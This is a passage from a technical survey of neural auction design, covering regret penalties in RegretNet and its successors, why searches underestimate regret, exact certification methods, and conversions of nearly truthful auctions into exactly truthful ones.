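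Regret does have a kink for some other violations. Suppose the seller keeps the sharp boundary at 1/2 but charges a bidder who reports $r$ above it $1/2 + h(r - 1/2)$. This raises revenue by $h/8$. But every winner can gain by reporting just above 1/2, so expected regret also rises by $h/8$. Any $\lambda$ above 1 therefore eliminates this violation. RegretNet's penalty can stop sellers from overcharging everyone on one side of a boundary in this way, but not from blurring the boundary.

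When a bidder's value comes from a finite list, expected regret grows in proportion to the size of any small violation. Suppose the value is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. A price of 0.6 earns 0.30, the most a truthful auction can. The seller could also sell to a bidder who reports 0.5 with a small probability $\varepsilon$, at a price of 0.5. Revenue would rise by $0.05\varepsilon$, but a bidder with value 0.6 could then gain $0.1\varepsilon$ by reporting 0.5. One bidder in ten has this value, so expected regret would rise by $0.01\varepsilon$, and any $\lambda$ above 5 would make the change unprofitable. With a hundred possible values and a price of 0.51, the same calculation gives a threshold of 50.

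Linear programming theory shows that a finite penalty also works against all other violations on such a grid. In the dual problem that Jiang and colleagues study, each constraint against a misreport has its own finite multiplier. Liu and colleagues give an explicit solution for one item, in which the multiplier on the constraint that stops a bidder from imitating the next lower value is the probability of a value at least as high as the bidder's own. Expected regret weights each value by its probability, so a single $\lambda$ is large enough if it exceeds the multiplier divided by that probability for every value. With ten equally likely values, the largest ratio is $0.9/0.1 = 9$. With a hundred, it is 99. As the grid becomes finer, the probability of each value approaches zero but the multipliers do not, so no finite $\lambda$ is large enough when values are continuous.

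Another way to create a kink is to penalise the square root of regret. In the window example, this penalty is $\sqrt{w^2/6} \approx 0.41w$, which is proportional to the width. The ALGnet loss of Rahme and colleagues, $-(\sqrt{P} - \sqrt{R}) + R$ for revenue $P$ and total regret $R$, includes this square root. With one bidder, the theorem behind the loss implies that $\sqrt{P} - \sqrt{R}$ cannot exceed the square root of the best truthful revenue. The extra $R$ then gives any auction with positive regret a strictly higher loss than the best truthful auction, so only a truthful auction can minimise the loss. Whether this holds for several bidders depends on whether the theorem extends to them, which Rahme and colleagues call a major open problem.

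Even an exact penalty does not guarantee a truthful result. For one bidder and two items, ALGnet earned 0.555 with a regret of 0.00055, so $\sqrt{P} - \sqrt{R} \approx 0.721$, compared with 0.741 for the optimal truthful menu. The truthful menu is clearly better by ALGnet's own loss, so the remaining regret comes from the training or the network. One likely difficulty is that $\sqrt{R}$ becomes extremely steep as regret approaches zero, so small errors in measuring regret can greatly change the training steps.

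### An average can hide large gains

DSIC requires zero regret for every bidder at every combination of values, but the penalty applies only to average regret. In the window example with $w = 0.06$, the 12% of bidders with values between 0.455 and 0.575 account for all of the regret, and the largest regret is 25 times the average. The average also depends on how bidders' values are distributed. If most bidders had values near 0.515, expected regret would approach 0.015 without any change to the auction.

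The rarer a violation is, the larger it can be for the same expected regret. If one profile in a thousand let a bidder gain 0.5 by misreporting, expected regret would be only 0.0005, within the limit of 0.001 that Dütting and colleagues report for their smaller auctions. If only one profile in a million allowed a violation, there would be a 53% chance that RegretNet's 640,000 training profiles included no such profile, and a 99% chance that its 10,000 test profiles included none.

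Even when expected regret is exactly zero, an auction can have exceptions to truthfulness. Suppose a seller charges 1/2 for an item, except that a bidder who reports exactly 0.7 pays 0.7. A bidder with this value could gain 0.2 by reporting 0.71, but a continuously distributed value has zero chance of being exactly 0.7, so expected regret is zero. Continuous allocation and payment rules prevent such exceptions for all values that can occur, because bidders with slightly different values would have nearly the same regret. RegretNet's rules are continuous, so this exception matters less in practice than the large gains some bidders could make by misreporting when average regret is small but positive.

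### The search can miss the best misreport

Training penalises only the gains from misreporting that gradient ascent finds, although the discussion so far has assumed that it measures regret exactly. If gradient ascent misses the best misreport, the penalty is too small. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (2020) compares this search to adversarial training, in which a program looks for inputs that make a neural network fail.

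A bidder who reports below 0.455 gets nothing, and one who reports above 0.515 gets the item at the same price whatever the report. Utility is therefore flat on both sides of the window, and a search that starts there never moves. With $w = 0.06$, 94% of random starting points fall outside the window.

Suppose training used one random start for each bidder and counted a failed search as zero regret. The chance of starting inside the window is $w$, so the measured regret would be $w^3/6$ instead of $w^2/6$. At $\lambda = 100$, the best width would rise from 0.0075 to 0.069. True expected regret would be about 0.0008, more than 80 times its value under the same penalty with an exact search.

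Real networks are rarely perfectly flat, and RegretNet reduces the problem by storing misreports and improving them on each pass. But the search can be slow. When Dütting and colleagues demonstrated it on a well-trained auction for one bidder and two items, ten random misreports needed 40 to 50 steps to reach the best report, while training takes 25 steps at a time. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) found that such searches can get stuck and that their results depend heavily on the step size and the number of steps and starts.

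Trying random misreports instead of using gradients avoids flat regions but works poorly with many items. Dütting and colleagues tested 100 random misreports for each profile. This was about four times faster and gave similar results in small auctions, but regret was higher in large ones. Their bound on the regret that random sampling misses explains why, because it includes a term proportional to $Q^{-1/D}$, where $Q$ is the number of misreports and $D$ is the number of values in each report. With ten items ($D = 10$), halving this term takes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as many misreports.

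### Smooth networks blur sharp boundaries

Many optimal auctions have sharp boundaries. For example, when an item has a fixed price, a bidder's chance of winning jumps when the bid reaches that price. RegretNet's allocation is a continuous function of the bids, so it can rise steeply but cannot jump.

Ivanov and colleagues plotted the allocations that RegretNet and RegretFormer learned for one bidder and two items, and both had smooth transitions where the optimal menu has sharp ones. RochetNet produced sharper boundaries. With item values uniform on [4, 16] and [4, 7], its revenue was 0.002 below the optimum, while RegretNet's was 0.047 below despite its small violations of truthfulness. Wang and colleagues saw the same contrast between RegretNet and their menu-based GemNet with two bidders.

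A blurred boundary is not untruthful in itself. A seller could draw a price at random between 0.455 and 0.515 and offer the item at that price. The chance of winning would rise smoothly across the window, exactly as in the worked example, but the auction would be truthful and earn 0.2495, only 0.2% below the optimum. The difference lies in the payments. For one item, truthfulness requires payments to rise with the value $v$ at a rate of exactly

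$$p'(v) = v\,g'(v),$$

where $g(v)$ is the probability of winning. Near a boundary, $g$ changes quickly and $p$ must change in step with it. RegretNet's two networks have to learn this relation, and even a small mismatch lets some bidders gain by misreporting.

Sharpening the boundary after training does not solve the problem. In the worked example, suppose the seller rounds the probability of winning to 0 below the midpoint of the window and to 1 above it, but leaves the price for each report unchanged. Truthful bidders with values above 0.515 would still pay 0.515, but they could now win for certain at 0.485 by reporting that value. Expected regret would rise from 0.0006 to 0.015. RochetNet, by contrast, can replace its softmax with an exact maximum because each menu option contains both an allocation and its price.

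## How large are the violations, and can they be measured?

Researchers who train an auction with a regret penalty usually report its remaining regret. This figure is a lower bound, because it is the gain from the best misreport that a search found. In a re-examination of published networks, You and colleagues found about the same regret as before for RegretNet, up to about three times as much for ALGnet, and up to several hundred times as much for RegretFormer. Other researchers have computed regret exactly, but only for small auctions.

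### Why a search gives only a lower bound

Finding one profitable misreport proves that regret is at least as large as the gain from it. Proving that regret is no larger requires showing that no other misreport gains more. The direct way is to try every misreport on a fine grid. If each bid can take 1,000 values, a bidder has a million possible reports for two items and $10^{30}$ for ten, which is too many for any computer to search. Even with two bidders and two items, You and colleagues needed 25.5 hours to search the grid for 10,000 test profiles.

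*When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026), which studies mechanisms where proxies act for the participants, proves that deciding whether a compactly described mechanism of this kind is exactly truthful is coNP-hard. No efficient method can therefore settle every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The paper also points out that statistical bounds on sampling error cannot correct an underestimate that arises in the search. Testing more profiles makes the average more precise, but the figures being averaged are still too low.

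### Four networks, four searches

The usual test starts from several random misreports, improves each one by gradient ascent, and keeps the best. You et al. compared the settings that four research teams used.

| Network | Step size | Random starts | Steps per start |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.1 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| ALGnet | 0.001 | 300 | 300 |
| RegretFormer | 0.1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| CITransNet | 0.001 | 100 | 200 |

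They then tested three of the networks with each other's settings, for three bidders and ten items with values uniform between 0 and 1. They left out CITransNet because it uses a different distribution of values.

| Network tested | RegretNet's search | ALGnet's search | RegretFormer's search |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.00162 | 0.00040 | 0.00155 |
| ALGnet | 0.00478 | 0.00156 | 0.00389 |
| RegretFormer | 0.01059 | 0.14402 | 0.00517 |

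No search setting found the most regret in every network. ALGnet's search found by far the most in RegretFormer, but the least in RegretNet and in ALGnet itself. It uses fewer starts and fewer steps than RegretNet's search, so its smaller step size must explain why it found more regret in RegretFormer. Large steps can jump over a narrow peak in the bidder's utility.

With small steps, the search may instead stop before it reaches a peak. Each step moves a bid by the step size times the slope of the utility, so 300 steps of size 0.001 move it by at most 0.3 times the steepest slope. With 300 starts, You and colleagues found a regret of 0.00014 in ALGnet after 100 steps, 0.00156 after 300, 0.00463 after 1,000 and 0.00467 after 2,000. Raising the number of starts to 1,000 increased the regret only slightly, to 0.00478.

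A search's result may level off before it finds the best misreport, because the search can reach only some of the local maxima. RegretNet's search is the most intensive of the four, yet it found less than a thirtieth of the regret that You and colleagues later found in RegretFormer.

### Changing one bid at a time

You and colleagues also derived a lower bound that does not depend on step sizes or random starts. Let $\mathrm{rgt}_{ij}$ be the most bidder $i$ can gain by changing only its bid for item $j$. Since this is one of the ways to misreport,

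$$\mathrm{rgt}_i \;\ge\; \max_j \mathrm{rgt}_{ij}.$$

With 1,000 grid values and ten items, computing the right side takes 10,000 trials per bidder and profile instead of $10^{30}$. The bound gives a quick check on published figures. For ALGnet with three bidders and ten items it is 0.00217, so the 0.00156 from ALGnet's own search must be too low, because that search missed gains available from changing a single bid.

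The bound can be far too low when a bidder can gain only by changing several bids together. Suppose a bidder values two items at 0.8 each, and the auction sells the pair for 1.2, or for 0.8 if both bids are below 0.5. Lowering one bid gains the bidder nothing, so the bound is zero, but lowering both gains 0.4.

The sum of the single-item gains, which You and colleagues call item-wise regret, can be used instead of the largest gain. In the two-item auctions where they could search the whole grid, true regret lay between the largest gain and the sum, or matched the sum. For ALGnet with two bidders, for example, the largest single-item gain averaged 0.00059, true regret 0.00072 and item-wise regret 0.00077. But the sum is not an upper bound on true regret either, since it is also zero in the example above.

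### A guided search

The single-item results are more useful as starting points. You and colleagues first find the best misreport for each item on the grid, then run gradient ascent from:

- the report that combines all of these single-item misreports;
- each single-item misreport with the other bids truthful;
- optionally, $k$ random variations of the combined report, $k$ random variations of the truthful report, and $k$ completely random reports.

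For RegretNet and ALGnet, the guided search sets $k$ to zero, which leaves 11 starts with ten items. With five bidders and ten items, it found a regret of 0.00525 in ALGnet in 1.19 hours. A search with 1,000 random starts and 2,000 steps took 216.9 hours and found 0.00524. With two bidders and two items, the guided search took 90 seconds and found 0.00071, close to the exact value of 0.00072.

The next table compares the regret from each network's original search with the regret from the guided search.

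| Auction | Network | Original search | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bidders, 2 items | RegretNet | 0.00026 | 0.00026 |
| 2 bidders, 2 items | ALGnet | 0.00071 | 0.00072 |
| 2 bidders, 2 items | RegretFormer | 0.00059 | 0.0217 |
| 3 bidders, 10 items | RegretNet | 0.00162 | 0.00162 |
| 3 bidders, 10 items | ALGnet | 0.00156 | 0.00473 |
| 3 bidders, 10 items | RegretFormer | 0.00517 | 0.366 |
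| 5 bidders, 10 items | RegretNet | 0.00472 | 0.00525 |
| 5 bidders, 10 items | ALGnet | 0.00248 | 0.0052 |

RegretNet's original figures hold up well, probably because Dütting and colleagues tested it thoroughly. With three bidders and ten items, ALGnet's regret is about three times as high as RegretNet's, although ALGnet had looked slightly more truthful. RegretFormer's regret of 0.366 is over 70 times the original figure and far too large to call the auction nearly truthful. This also casts doubt on its lead in revenue.

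A stricter regret budget hardly helped. With two bidders and two items, cutting RegretFormer's budget from 0.001 to 0.0001 lowered the regret found by the original search by 93%, from 0.00059 to 0.00004, but lowered the regret found by the guided search by only 15%, from 0.0217 to 0.0183. The training method of Ivanov and colleagues penalises only the gains that gradient ascent finds, so the network can meet its budget by becoming harder to search instead of more truthful. An and Du warn more generally that a weak search can produce auctions that merely appear truthful.

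The original tests also underestimated CITransNet's regret. With two bidders and five items, the estimate rose from 0.00011 to 0.00069 under the guided search. With three bidders and ten items, it rose twentyfold, from 0.00024 to 0.00482.

The guided search also gives only lower bounds, so it cannot certify that any auction is nearly truthful. For ALGnet with three bidders and ten items, it found slightly less regret (0.00473) than RegretNet's slower search (0.00478). The guided search still needs tuning, too. For RegretFormer, You and colleagues set $k$ to 80, which gives 251 starts with ten items, and a new network might need yet another setting. The figures for RegretNet are more convincing than the others because two very different searches gave similar results, but both could have missed the same misreport.

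### Computing regret exactly

In *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, Michael Curry and colleagues replaced the search with integer programming, which can prove that no better misreport exists. Their method relies on the simple structure of many neural networks. A common building block, the ReLU unit, outputs its input $z$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. If $z$ always lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, the output $x$ is exactly described by a switch $\delta$, which is 0 or 1, and four linear constraints:

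$$x \ge 0, \qquad x \ge z, \qquad x \le u\,\delta, \qquad x \le z - l(1-\delta).$$

When $\delta = 1$, these constraints force $x = z$, and when $\delta = 0$, they force $x = 0$. Writing out every unit this way turns the whole network into linear constraints and switches. A solver maximises one bidder's utility over all its possible reports, with its true values and the rival bids fixed. It divides the problem into cases by setting some of the switches, and calculates an upper limit on utility in each case. It can discard any case whose limit is no higher than the utility from the best misreport found so far. When no cases are left, that misreport is the best one.

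RegretNet does not fit this format, so Curry and colleagues changed it in three ways:

1. **Allocation.** They replaced the softmax with sparsemax, which picks the set of probabilities closest to the scores and consists of linear pieces. A softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while sparsemax turns them into 1, 0 and 0.
2. **Payment fraction.** They replaced the sigmoid with a similar function made of straight lines.
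3. **Individual rationality.** RegretNet multiplies the payment fraction by the value of the allocation, and a product of two unknowns is not linear. Curry and colleagues either used a solver that can handle such products, or let the network output payments directly and penalised it for overcharging. With the penalty, at most 5.5% of test profiles had a violation of individual rationality, and the largest was 0.0083.

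They also trained the networks so that more units were always on or always off, since these need no switch. With one bidder and two items, this cut the average solving time from 26 to 7 seconds per profile.

The table gives the first bidder's average regret in networks trained this way, with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The search used 1,000 steps of gradient ascent.

| Auction | Individual rationality | Regret from search | Exact regret | Seconds per profile |
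|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bidder, 2 items | Built in | 0.003 | 0.004 | 7.2 |
| 1 bidder, 2 items | Penalised | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.03 |
| 2 bidders, 2 items | Built in | 0.008 | 0.013 | 5.8 |
| 2 bidders, 2 items | Penalised | 0.006 | 0.011 | 5.5 |

Even in these tiny auctions, gradient ascent found only between 53% and 84% of the exact regret across all the networks. The comparison is approximate because Curry and colleagues used different random profiles for the two measurements. A few profiles with two bidders had a regret of about 0.1, many times the average.

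Each certificate covers one bidder at one profile. An average over 1,000 certified profiles estimates expected regret with only sampling error, but it does not bound the regret at profiles outside the sample. The method also slows down as items are added, because each item adds a dimension to the misreports. With three bidders, the average time per profile rose from 5 seconds for two items to 72 seconds for three items. With two bidders and three items it was 161 seconds, so certifying one bidder at 1,000 profiles would take almost two days.

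The certified networks also had higher regret than the original RegretNet, and Curry and colleagues could not tell whether their changes or their training settings caused this. *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* notes that measuring regret exactly does not remove it.

### Verifying a whole auction for one item

With a single item, a solver can check every bid profile at once. An auction without lotteries can be made truthful if its allocation is monotone, meaning that a winner who raises its bid still wins. The winner then pays the lowest bid that would have won, as in Myerson's auction, so the seller has to verify only the allocation network.

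Guo and colleagues used this fact to verify auctions for bidders with correlated values. For each bidder $i$ and each other outcome $j$ (a rival wins, or nobody does), their program looks for the worst violation:

$$\max_{b,\; b_i' \ge b_i} \; b_i' - b_i \quad \text{subject to } i \text{ winning at } (b_i, b_{-i}) \text{ and } j \text{ at } (b_i', b_{-i}).$$

The rival bids $b_{-i}$ are unknowns here, whereas Curry and colleagues fixed them. With five bidders there are 25 such programs. The allocation counts as verified only if every program has either a maximum of zero or no solution.

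The networks must be small for this to work. In the main method, each has two hidden layers of 20 units and learns to imitate a rule that gives the item to the bidder with the highest marginal profit, a quantity related to Myerson's virtual value. With correlated values, this rule is often not monotone, but a small network tends to smooth out the violations. With two bidders, the first attempt passed verification for all but two distributions, which Guo and colleagues had designed to be difficult. With three to five bidders, at least six of ten attempts passed for every distribution. A failed check also produces counterexamples, which further training can penalise.

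With five bidders, the verified auctions earned on average 0.87% less than an upper limit on truthful revenue, compared with 2.4% less for Myerson's auction. Guo and colleagues also verified a one-item version of RegretNet with 50 units per layer, after discarding its trained payment network and calculating the payments from the allocation. All of these auctions passed verification, which took between 21 and 100 minutes for each of the ten with five bidders. On average they earned 2.8% less than the upper limit, slightly worse than Myerson's auction.

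In principle, "verified" means zero regret, but integer-programming solvers work with rounded numbers and accept small errors, and Guo and colleagues do not state a tolerance. An error in the maximum itself would do little harm. If its true value were $\varepsilon$ instead of zero, a bidder who loses with a truthful bid of $v$ could win with a lower bid, but only one between $v - \varepsilon$ and $v$. It would therefore pay at least $v - \varepsilon$ and gain at most $\varepsilon$. For comparison, Curry and colleagues found differences of about one millionth between their networks' outputs and the solver's. The regret of 0.0001 that Guo and colleagues tolerated while training RegretNet does not apply here, because it depended on the payment network that they later discarded.

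The method extends to identical items when each bidder wants only one. With different items, a bidder can raise one bid while lowering another, so checking that higher bids keep winning is no longer enough.

### Estimating violations from samples

A statistical approach is to estimate from sampled values how far an auction is from truthful, and to calculate how wrong the estimate could be. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019), in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, did this for a measure based on the Bayesian notion of truthfulness:

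$$\gamma = \max_{i,\, v_i,\, r} \; \mathbb{E}_{v_{-i}}\big[\, u_i(v_i; (r, v_{-i})) - u_i(v_i; v) \,\big].$$

The quantity $\gamma$ is the most that any bidder could gain on average by a misreport $r$ chosen before it learns the rival bids. An auction is Bayesian incentive compatible (BIC) exactly when $\gamma$ is zero. To estimate $\gamma$, Balcan and colleagues draw $N$ samples of the rivals' values, compute the average gain for every pair of true and reported values on a grid, and take the largest.

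The grid can miss a profitable misreport, because utility jumps at the bid where a bidder starts to win. Suppose a bidder in a first-price auction has value 1, and the highest rival bids in four samples all lie between 0.775 and 0.85. Bidding just above 0.85 always wins and gains almost 0.15. A grid of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 finds no gain, because the first four bids always lose and a bid of 1 leaves no profit. If the rival bids are instead 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the same grid finds a gain of 0.25, fairly close to the best possible 0.3. Balcan and colleagues prove that the jumps are spread out enough for a fine grid to work in several common auctions, including first-price auctions and those that search engines use to sell advertising slots.

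Sampling adds a second error. If utilities lie between −1 and 1, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the true $\gamma$ exceeds the highest average gain in the sample by at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2d}{N}\ln\frac{eN}{d}} + 2\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}},$$

where $n$ is the number of bidders and $d$ measures how complicated the utility functions are. For two bidders, 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, this is 0.12 even if $d$ is only 1. Such a margin is good enough to detect strong incentives to misreport in a first-price auction, but it is far larger than the regret of most neural auctions.

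Balcan and colleagues did not apply their method to neural networks, and its grid would again grow exponentially with the number of items. A low $\gamma$ also does not imply low regret. The half-price auction described earlier, in which the higher of two bidders pays half its own bid, has a $\gamma$ of zero but an expected regret of 1/8 per bidder. Balcan and colleagues deliberately leave out DSIC violations because DSIC must hold at every profile, however unlikely, and a sample cannot rule out a violation at a profile it does not contain.

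### Looking inside a trained auction

All of these methods examine what an auction does with bids. *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead studies what a trained CITransNet represents internally. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool also used to study language models, which approximates a network's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a long list, in the hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning. The list here had 512 features, with at most 32 active for any pair of bidder and item. Replacing the network's activity with this reconstruction barely changed the auction's allocations and payments.

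Kong and colleagues then strengthened or weakened each feature and recorded the effect on outcomes such as revenue and the bidders' utility. In an auction with two bidders and five items, 165 features steadily moved an outcome in the direction the researchers had predicted. When they repeated the search for misreports after each change, strengthening 26 of these features significantly raised regret and strengthening 17 lowered it. One of the strongest was a feature that is active when a bidder wins most of the items cheaply. Doubling it raised average regret by 0.033.

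In a separate one-item auction, where Myerson's solution is known, one CITransNet feature was almost inactive when the optimal auction would leave the item unsold. Given a random pair of one such case and one sale, the feature's activity alone was enough to tell them apart about 96% of the time. Removing the feature moved the auction slightly further from Myerson's, and doubling it moved the auction slightly closer. CITransNet had thus learned something like a reserve price without having one programmed in.

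This kind of audit can suggest where a violation comes from but cannot show how large it is. Kong and colleagues measured regret with 20 random starts, 200 steps and a step size of 0.001, repeated three times. CITransNet's original test used more starts with the same number of steps and step size, yet it missed most of the regret that You and colleagues later found.

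## Can a nearly truthful auction be converted into an exactly truthful one?

A nearly truthful auction with one bidder can be made exactly truthful. The seller lists the auction's outcomes as a menu, lowers every price by the same percentage and lets the bidder choose. The seller loses little revenue if expected regret was small. With several bidders whose values are independent, more elaborate methods can make the auction Bayesian incentive compatible (BIC), meaning that truthful bidding is best only on average over the rivals' values. No general method is known for achieving dominant-strategy incentive compatibility (DSIC), under which truthful bidding is best whatever the rivals bid.

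### One bidder: discount the menu

Suppose a trained mechanism for one bidder earns revenue $R$ and has expected regret $\varepsilon$. If the bidder may instead pick its favourite from all the options the mechanism could assign, the mechanism becomes exactly truthful, for the same reason that RochetNet is truthful.

Letting bidders choose freely from the menu can cost the seller much of its revenue, however small the regret. Suppose the menu offers item 1 for 10 and item 2 for 1, and the mechanism assigns item 1 to a bidder who values the items at 12 and 3.01. The bidder's utility is 2 from item 1 and would be 2.01 from item 2, so its regret is 0.01. If it can choose, it takes item 2, and the seller earns 1 instead of 10.

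A 1% discount on every price prevents this. It takes 0.10 off item 1 but only 0.01 off item 2, so the utilities become 2.10 and 2.02. The bidder keeps item 1 and pays 9.90.

The general proof follows the same reasoning. Call a bidder's full list of values its type. Suppose the mechanism assigns type $v$ an option with price $p$ and utility $u$. By the definition of regret, any other option, with price $q$, gives this type at most $u + \mathrm{rgt}(v)$. After a discount of a fraction $\eta$, its own option gives $u + \eta p$ and the other gives at most $u + \mathrm{rgt}(v) + \eta q$. It therefore switches only if

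$$\eta p \le \mathrm{rgt}(v) + \eta q, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad q \ge p - \frac{\mathrm{rgt}(v)}{\eta}.$$

Its new payment is at least $(1-\eta)\big(p - \mathrm{rgt}(v)/\eta\big)$. Averaging over all types gives a revenue of at least

$$(1-\eta)\left(R - \frac{\varepsilon}{\eta}\right).$$

The mechanism remains individually rational because the discount only lowers the price of each type's original option. With $\eta = \sqrt{\varepsilon}$, the revenue bound is $(1-\sqrt{\varepsilon})(R-\sqrt{\varepsilon})$. Gonczarowski and Weinberg (2018), in *The Sample Complexity of Up-to-$\varepsilon$ Multi-Dimensional Revenue Maximization*, trace the argument to Noam Nisan, around 2005. They state it for mechanisms where no type has regret above $\varepsilon$, but the proof only requires that average regret be at most $\varepsilon$. The bound is largest at $\eta = \sqrt{\varepsilon/R}$, where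 it equals $(\sqrt{R}-\sqrt{\varepsilon})^2$, the formula behind ALGnet's loss.

RegretNet earned 0.554 with one bidder and two items with uniformly distributed values. If its expected regret was 0.001, the discounted menu is guaranteed to earn at least 0.508, compared with 0.549 for the optimal menu. This bound is pessimistic because it assumes that every type switches to the cheapest option its regret allows. But any conversion must lose revenue of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ in some cases, because the auction in the window example earned more than every truthful auction by an amount of that order.

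The seller must find the bidder's favourite option exactly, which is difficult in practice because there are infinitely many possible reports to search. The seller can instead run the network on a fine grid of reports and offer only the resulting options. As with MenuNet, the grid preserves truthfulness, but the rounding slightly increases the regret that the discount has to cover.

### Why the discount fails with several bidders

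The rivals' bids determine each bidder's menu, and discounting all the menus at once can break even a truthful auction. Suppose bidders A and B in a second-price auction value the item at 0.80 and 0.75, and the seller takes 10% off the price each one faces. A now faces a price of 0.675 and B a price of 0.72, so both want the item, but the seller has only one.

The seller could give the item to the higher bidder, but then B can bid 0.85, win at 0.72 and gain 0.03. The seller could instead give each bidder a half chance of the item at half the price. A's utility is then 0.0625, but if A bids 0.84, B's price rises to 0.756 and B drops out. A then gets the whole item, doubling its utility to 0.125. Wang and colleagues identify this as the general flaw in scaling down clashing allocations, because a bidder's report changes its rivals' menus, and the rivals' choices then change what the bidder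 receives.

### Conversion to BIC by surrogate matching

Daskalakis and Weinberg (2011), in *On Optimal Multi-Dimensional Mechanism Design*, found a way to let bidders improve their reports without changing their rivals' incentives. They adapted a technique that Jason Hartline, Robert Kleinberg and Azarakhsh Malekian had developed for maximising welfare, the total value that bidders get from the allocation. The method assumes that the seller knows the distribution of each bidder's type and that types are independent across bidders, although one bidder's values for different items may be correlated.

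Before the original auction runs, each bidder goes through a separate preliminary auction:

1. The program draws a large number of "surrogates" from the bidder's own type distribution. It also draws "replicas" from this distribution and adds the real bidder to them, so that there are as many replicas as surrogates.
2. It calculates what each surrogate is worth to each replica. This is the average utility that a bidder of the replica's type would get by reporting the surrogate's type in the original auction, with prices reduced by a fraction $\eta$.
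3. It runs a VCG auction in which the replicas compete for the surrogates. Each replica can win at most one.
4. The real bidder's surrogate enters the original auction in its place. The bidder receives what the surrogate wins and pays the discounted price plus the VCG payment from step 3.

If the real bidder wins no surrogate, a random leftover surrogate enters the auction in its place, but the bidder gets nothing and pays nothing. The original auction runs only once, so it never hands out an item twice.

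The result is exactly BIC. In a VCG auction, a bidder does best by reporting truthfully if the program has calculated its values for the surrogates correctly. Those values are averages over the rivals' reports, so they are correct only if the rivals' surrogates have the same distribution as the rivals' true types. They do, because a truthful bidder is statistically identical to its replicas, so the surrogate that represents it is a random draw from the original distribution.

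To see how much revenue survives, compare the VCG matching with one that pairs each replica with a surrogate of its own type, which is possible for almost all of them when there are many. With its own type, a replica gets its truthful utility plus the discount on that price. In the VCG matching, it gets at most its truthful utility, plus its regret, plus the discount on its surrogate's price. VCG picks the matching with the highest total, so its discounts can fall short of the own-type discounts by at most the total regret. Since discounts are a fraction $\eta$ of prices, the prices fall short by at most the total regret divided by $\eta$. With $n$ bidders, the new auction earns at least

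$$(1-\eta)\left(R - \frac{n\varepsilon}{\eta}\right),$$

apart from a sampling error that vanishes as the number of replicas grows. The published theorems assume that no type can gain more than $\varepsilon$ on average over the rivals' values, but this argument again uses only the average over types. Expected regret as measured for RegretNet is therefore enough, because a bidder who sees the rival bids before choosing a misreport can gain at least as much as one who does not.

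For two bidders and two items, RegretNet earned 0.878, and You and colleagues measured a regret of 0.00026 per bidder. With the best $\eta$, the lower bound on the converted auction's revenue is 0.836, just below the 0.839 that a seller can earn by selling the items as a pair in a DSIC auction. The converted auction might earn more than this bound, but it is not guaranteed to improve on a simple design.

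### Getting the averages exactly right

Step 2 is hard to carry out because, with ten bidders and 100 types each, every average covers $100^9$ combinations of rival types. Estimating the averages from samples is not enough, because *Optimal Multi-Dimensional Mechanism Design* (2012) proves exact BIC only if the program uses each bidder's exact value for each surrogate.

*An Efficient $\varepsilon$-BIC to BIC Transformation and Its Application to Black-Box Reduction* (Cai, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of the problem with estimating a bidder's utility from samples. Suppose a surrogate brings its bidder a utility of 1 with probability 0.2% and a loss of about 0.001 otherwise. The true average utility is 0.001, so the bidder should want the surrogate. But 100 samples miss the rare gain 82% of the time, and the program would then discard the surrogate as unprofitable. The auction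 is no longer exactly truthful, because the program's treatment of the bidder depends on more than the true average utility.

Their solution is to match bidders to surrogates at random, with probabilities that depend on the averages through a softmax. A sampling procedure called a Bernoulli race can draw matches with exactly these probabilities using only random samples of the utilities, without calculating the averages. A softmax breaks truthfulness in RochetNet, but here payments restore it. The softmax maximises the bidder's average utility minus an amount that depends only on the matching probabilities, so charging the bidder that amount gives them the same objective as the program. Bidders can also be matched to no surrogate, which limits how often they get a harmful match that the seller would have to compensate them for.

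With values scaled between 0 and 1, the revenue loss is of order $n\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The method needs only samples of bidders' types, and it works whenever the seller may leave a bidder with nothing, as in an ordinary auction. A second version also covers decisions such as whether to build a public project, but it requires full knowledge of the type distributions. Its revenue loss is of order $nK\varepsilon$, where $K$ is the largest number of types any bidder can have.

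Both versions run in time polynomial in the number of types, but that number grows exponentially with the number of items. With ten items and ten possible values for each, a bidder has ten billion possible types. Gonczarowski and Weinberg note that, except in symmetric cases, the number of samples the conversion needs is also exponential in the number of items, and they leave open whether fewer would be enough.

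### Conversion without loss of welfare

Surrogate matching can lower welfare, because some bidders win no surrogate. Conitzer, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Welfare-Preserving $\varepsilon$-BIC to BIC Transformation with Negligible Revenue Loss*, avoid this for bidders with independent types from finite lists. For each bidder, they draw a graph with an arrow from every type to each type whose outcome it likes at least as much as its own, on average over the rivals' values. They then repeat two operations until no type prefers another's outcome:

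- **Rotate outcomes.** If the arrows form a loop and at least one type in it would strictly gain, each type takes the outcome and payment of the next. Two equally likely types that prefer each other's outcomes simply swap. If one type is more common, it swaps only part of the time.
- **Cut payments.** Once no such loop remains, the program lowers the payment of a type that still prefers another outcome. It makes the same cut for every type that would otherwise start to prefer the newly cheapened outcome.

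A rotation relabels a bidder's reports before they enter the original auction but leaves their overall distribution unchanged. The other bidders' incentives therefore stay the same, and the auction never allocates an item twice. Rotations do not reduce revenue, and neither operation lowers welfare.

If no type can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by misreporting, the payment cuts reduce revenue by at most $\varepsilon$ times the total number of types. The loss is far smaller in an example by Conitzer and colleagues, where 99 of 100 equally likely types pay 1 for one outcome, and the last pays 10 for another but would gain $\varepsilon$ by switching. The seller cuts only the last type's payment, by $\varepsilon$, and loses $\varepsilon/100$ on average. Surrogate matching discounts every payment and loses at least 12 times as much.

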